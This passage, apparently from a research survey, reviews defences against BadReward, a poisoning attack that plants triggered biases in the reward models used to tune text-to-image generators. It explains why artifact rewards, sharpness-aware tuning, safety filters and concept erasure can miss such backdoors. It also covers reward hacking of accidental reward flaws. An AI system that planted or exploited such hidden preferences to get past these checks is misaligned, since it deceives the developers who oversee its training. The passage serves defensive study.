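Some of BadReward's results suggest that the check would work if developers looked at individual subjects. On prompts with triggers, PickScore fell from 22.80 to 21.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. That drop is about three-quarters of the gain in the Flow-GRPO experiments from tuning the same generator directly on PickScore, though the prompts were different. But if only 1% of test prompts contain a trigger, a 5% fall on those prompts lowers the overall average by 0.05%, which is less than PickScore changed on ordinary prompts. Developers should therefore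 compare scores before and after tuning for each common phrase.

### Remedies for accidental errors

Most research on bad rewards studies reward hacking that exploits accidental flaws. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tuned the generator Janus-Pro with several rewards. The preference reward HPS led to oversaturated colours, while rewards based on recognising objects led to simple, less varied scenes. All the rewards produced distorted shapes, such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets. Combining two rewards helped only partly.

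Such errors are easier to notice than a planted preference because they affect many kinds of prompts and make the pictures visibly worse. A developer who looks at samples during training can see the problem and stop the run. A poisoned generator produces normal pictures for most prompts and attractive bowls of strawberries for a few, so even someone who looks at the strawberries may see nothing wrong.

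Remedies for accidental errors can miss planted ones because poisoned images need not contain visual faults. Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward from about 200 example images to penalise such faults. In pairs with one faulty image, it scored the faultless image higher 80% of the time, compared with 68% for the best existing reward model they tried. According to the supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, the vision-language model behind ArtifactReward looks for problems such as irregular lighting and blending errors, and has instructions to ignore deliberate artistic styles. It would therefore pass a well-drawn strawberry or a cat in anime style, even if poisoning had caused them to appear.

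Reward sharpness-aware fine-tuning takes a different approach. Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that generators exploit places where a tiny change to the picture raises the score steeply. They replace the score with the lowest score nearby:

$$\tilde r(x) = \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho} r(x+\delta).$$

In practice, they estimate this minimum by taking one small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. They also make a similar small change to the generator's weights before calculating each update. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this improved all three automatic preference scores for each of the four tuning methods tested. In a study with 17 people, pictures from larger generators tuned this way won 57% to 65% of comparisons on visual appeal.

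Kim and Sim's method is unlikely to remove a planted preference. A small change to the pixels doesn't remove the strawberries from a picture, so a preference for strawberries doesn't depend on a narrow peak in the score. If the reward is linear in the pixels, the method subtracts the same amount from every picture and leaves the bonus for strawberries unchanged. An easily fooled encoder is not linear, so the effect could differ, but Kim and Sim did not test poisoned rewards. They also worked with methods that adjust the generator directly along the reward model's gradient, and left others, such as DPO, for future work.

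### Filters on the finished images

Developers often check generated images for unsafe content before showing them to users. Duan and colleagues tested the Stable Diffusion Safety Checker and Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images, on images from their poisoned generators. They used 256 images for each target concept.

Q16 stopped 149 of the 159 images that contained blood, which reduced bloody images from 62.11% to 3.91% of everything generated. But it also stopped 43 of the 97 images without blood, so it rejected 75% of all images. Of the 64 images it let through, 10 still contained blood. The Safety Checker stopped only eight of the bloody images, which left the rate at 58.98%.

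For the other five concepts, neither filter lowered the rate by more than 2.73 percentage points, or seven images out of 256. The filters may not be at fault, because strawberries, eyeglasses and bald heads are not unsafe. Duan and colleagues note that methods that steer the generator away from a fixed list of unsafe concepts during image generation have the same limitation.

A developer who knew about the strawberries could write a filter for them and generate a new picture whenever the filter found any. At a concept appearance rate of 90%, getting one picture without strawberries would take ten attempts on average. That might do as a temporary measure while the developer retrains the generator.

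### Erasing the concept

Concept erasure changes the generator's weights so that it no longer draws a particular thing. To erase strawberries, for example, a common version trains the generator to respond to a prompt containing "strawberry" as the original generator would respond to the same prompt without that word. Other parts of the training preserve its responses to unrelated prompts.

To use concept erasure, the developer has to name the concept in a prompt. Duan and colleagues did not test erasure, but they object that BadReward plants a bias in the reward rather than a single explicit concept. This objection is stronger for the reward model than for the tuned generator, which draws strawberries that anyone can see and name, although it is harder to notice that something is wrong with them.

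Even if the defender can name the planted concept, erasing it may be the wrong repair. The generator would stop drawing strawberries when asked, yet it might still add them to fruit bowls, because the planted behaviour responds to the word "fruit". For the attack that links "attractive" with black skin, successful erasure would remove Black people from the generator's pictures, which would be much worse than the original problem.

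A developer who has found the trigger has better options. They can train the generator to respond to fruit prompts as it did before tuning, which doesn't require naming the concept. They can also tune the generator further with a clean reward model on prompts that contain the trigger. This weakened the planted "joker" behaviour, but Duan and colleagues did not try it on BadReward. The most thorough repair is to remove the suspicious fruit pairs from the preference data, train a new reward model, and use it to tune the original generator again.
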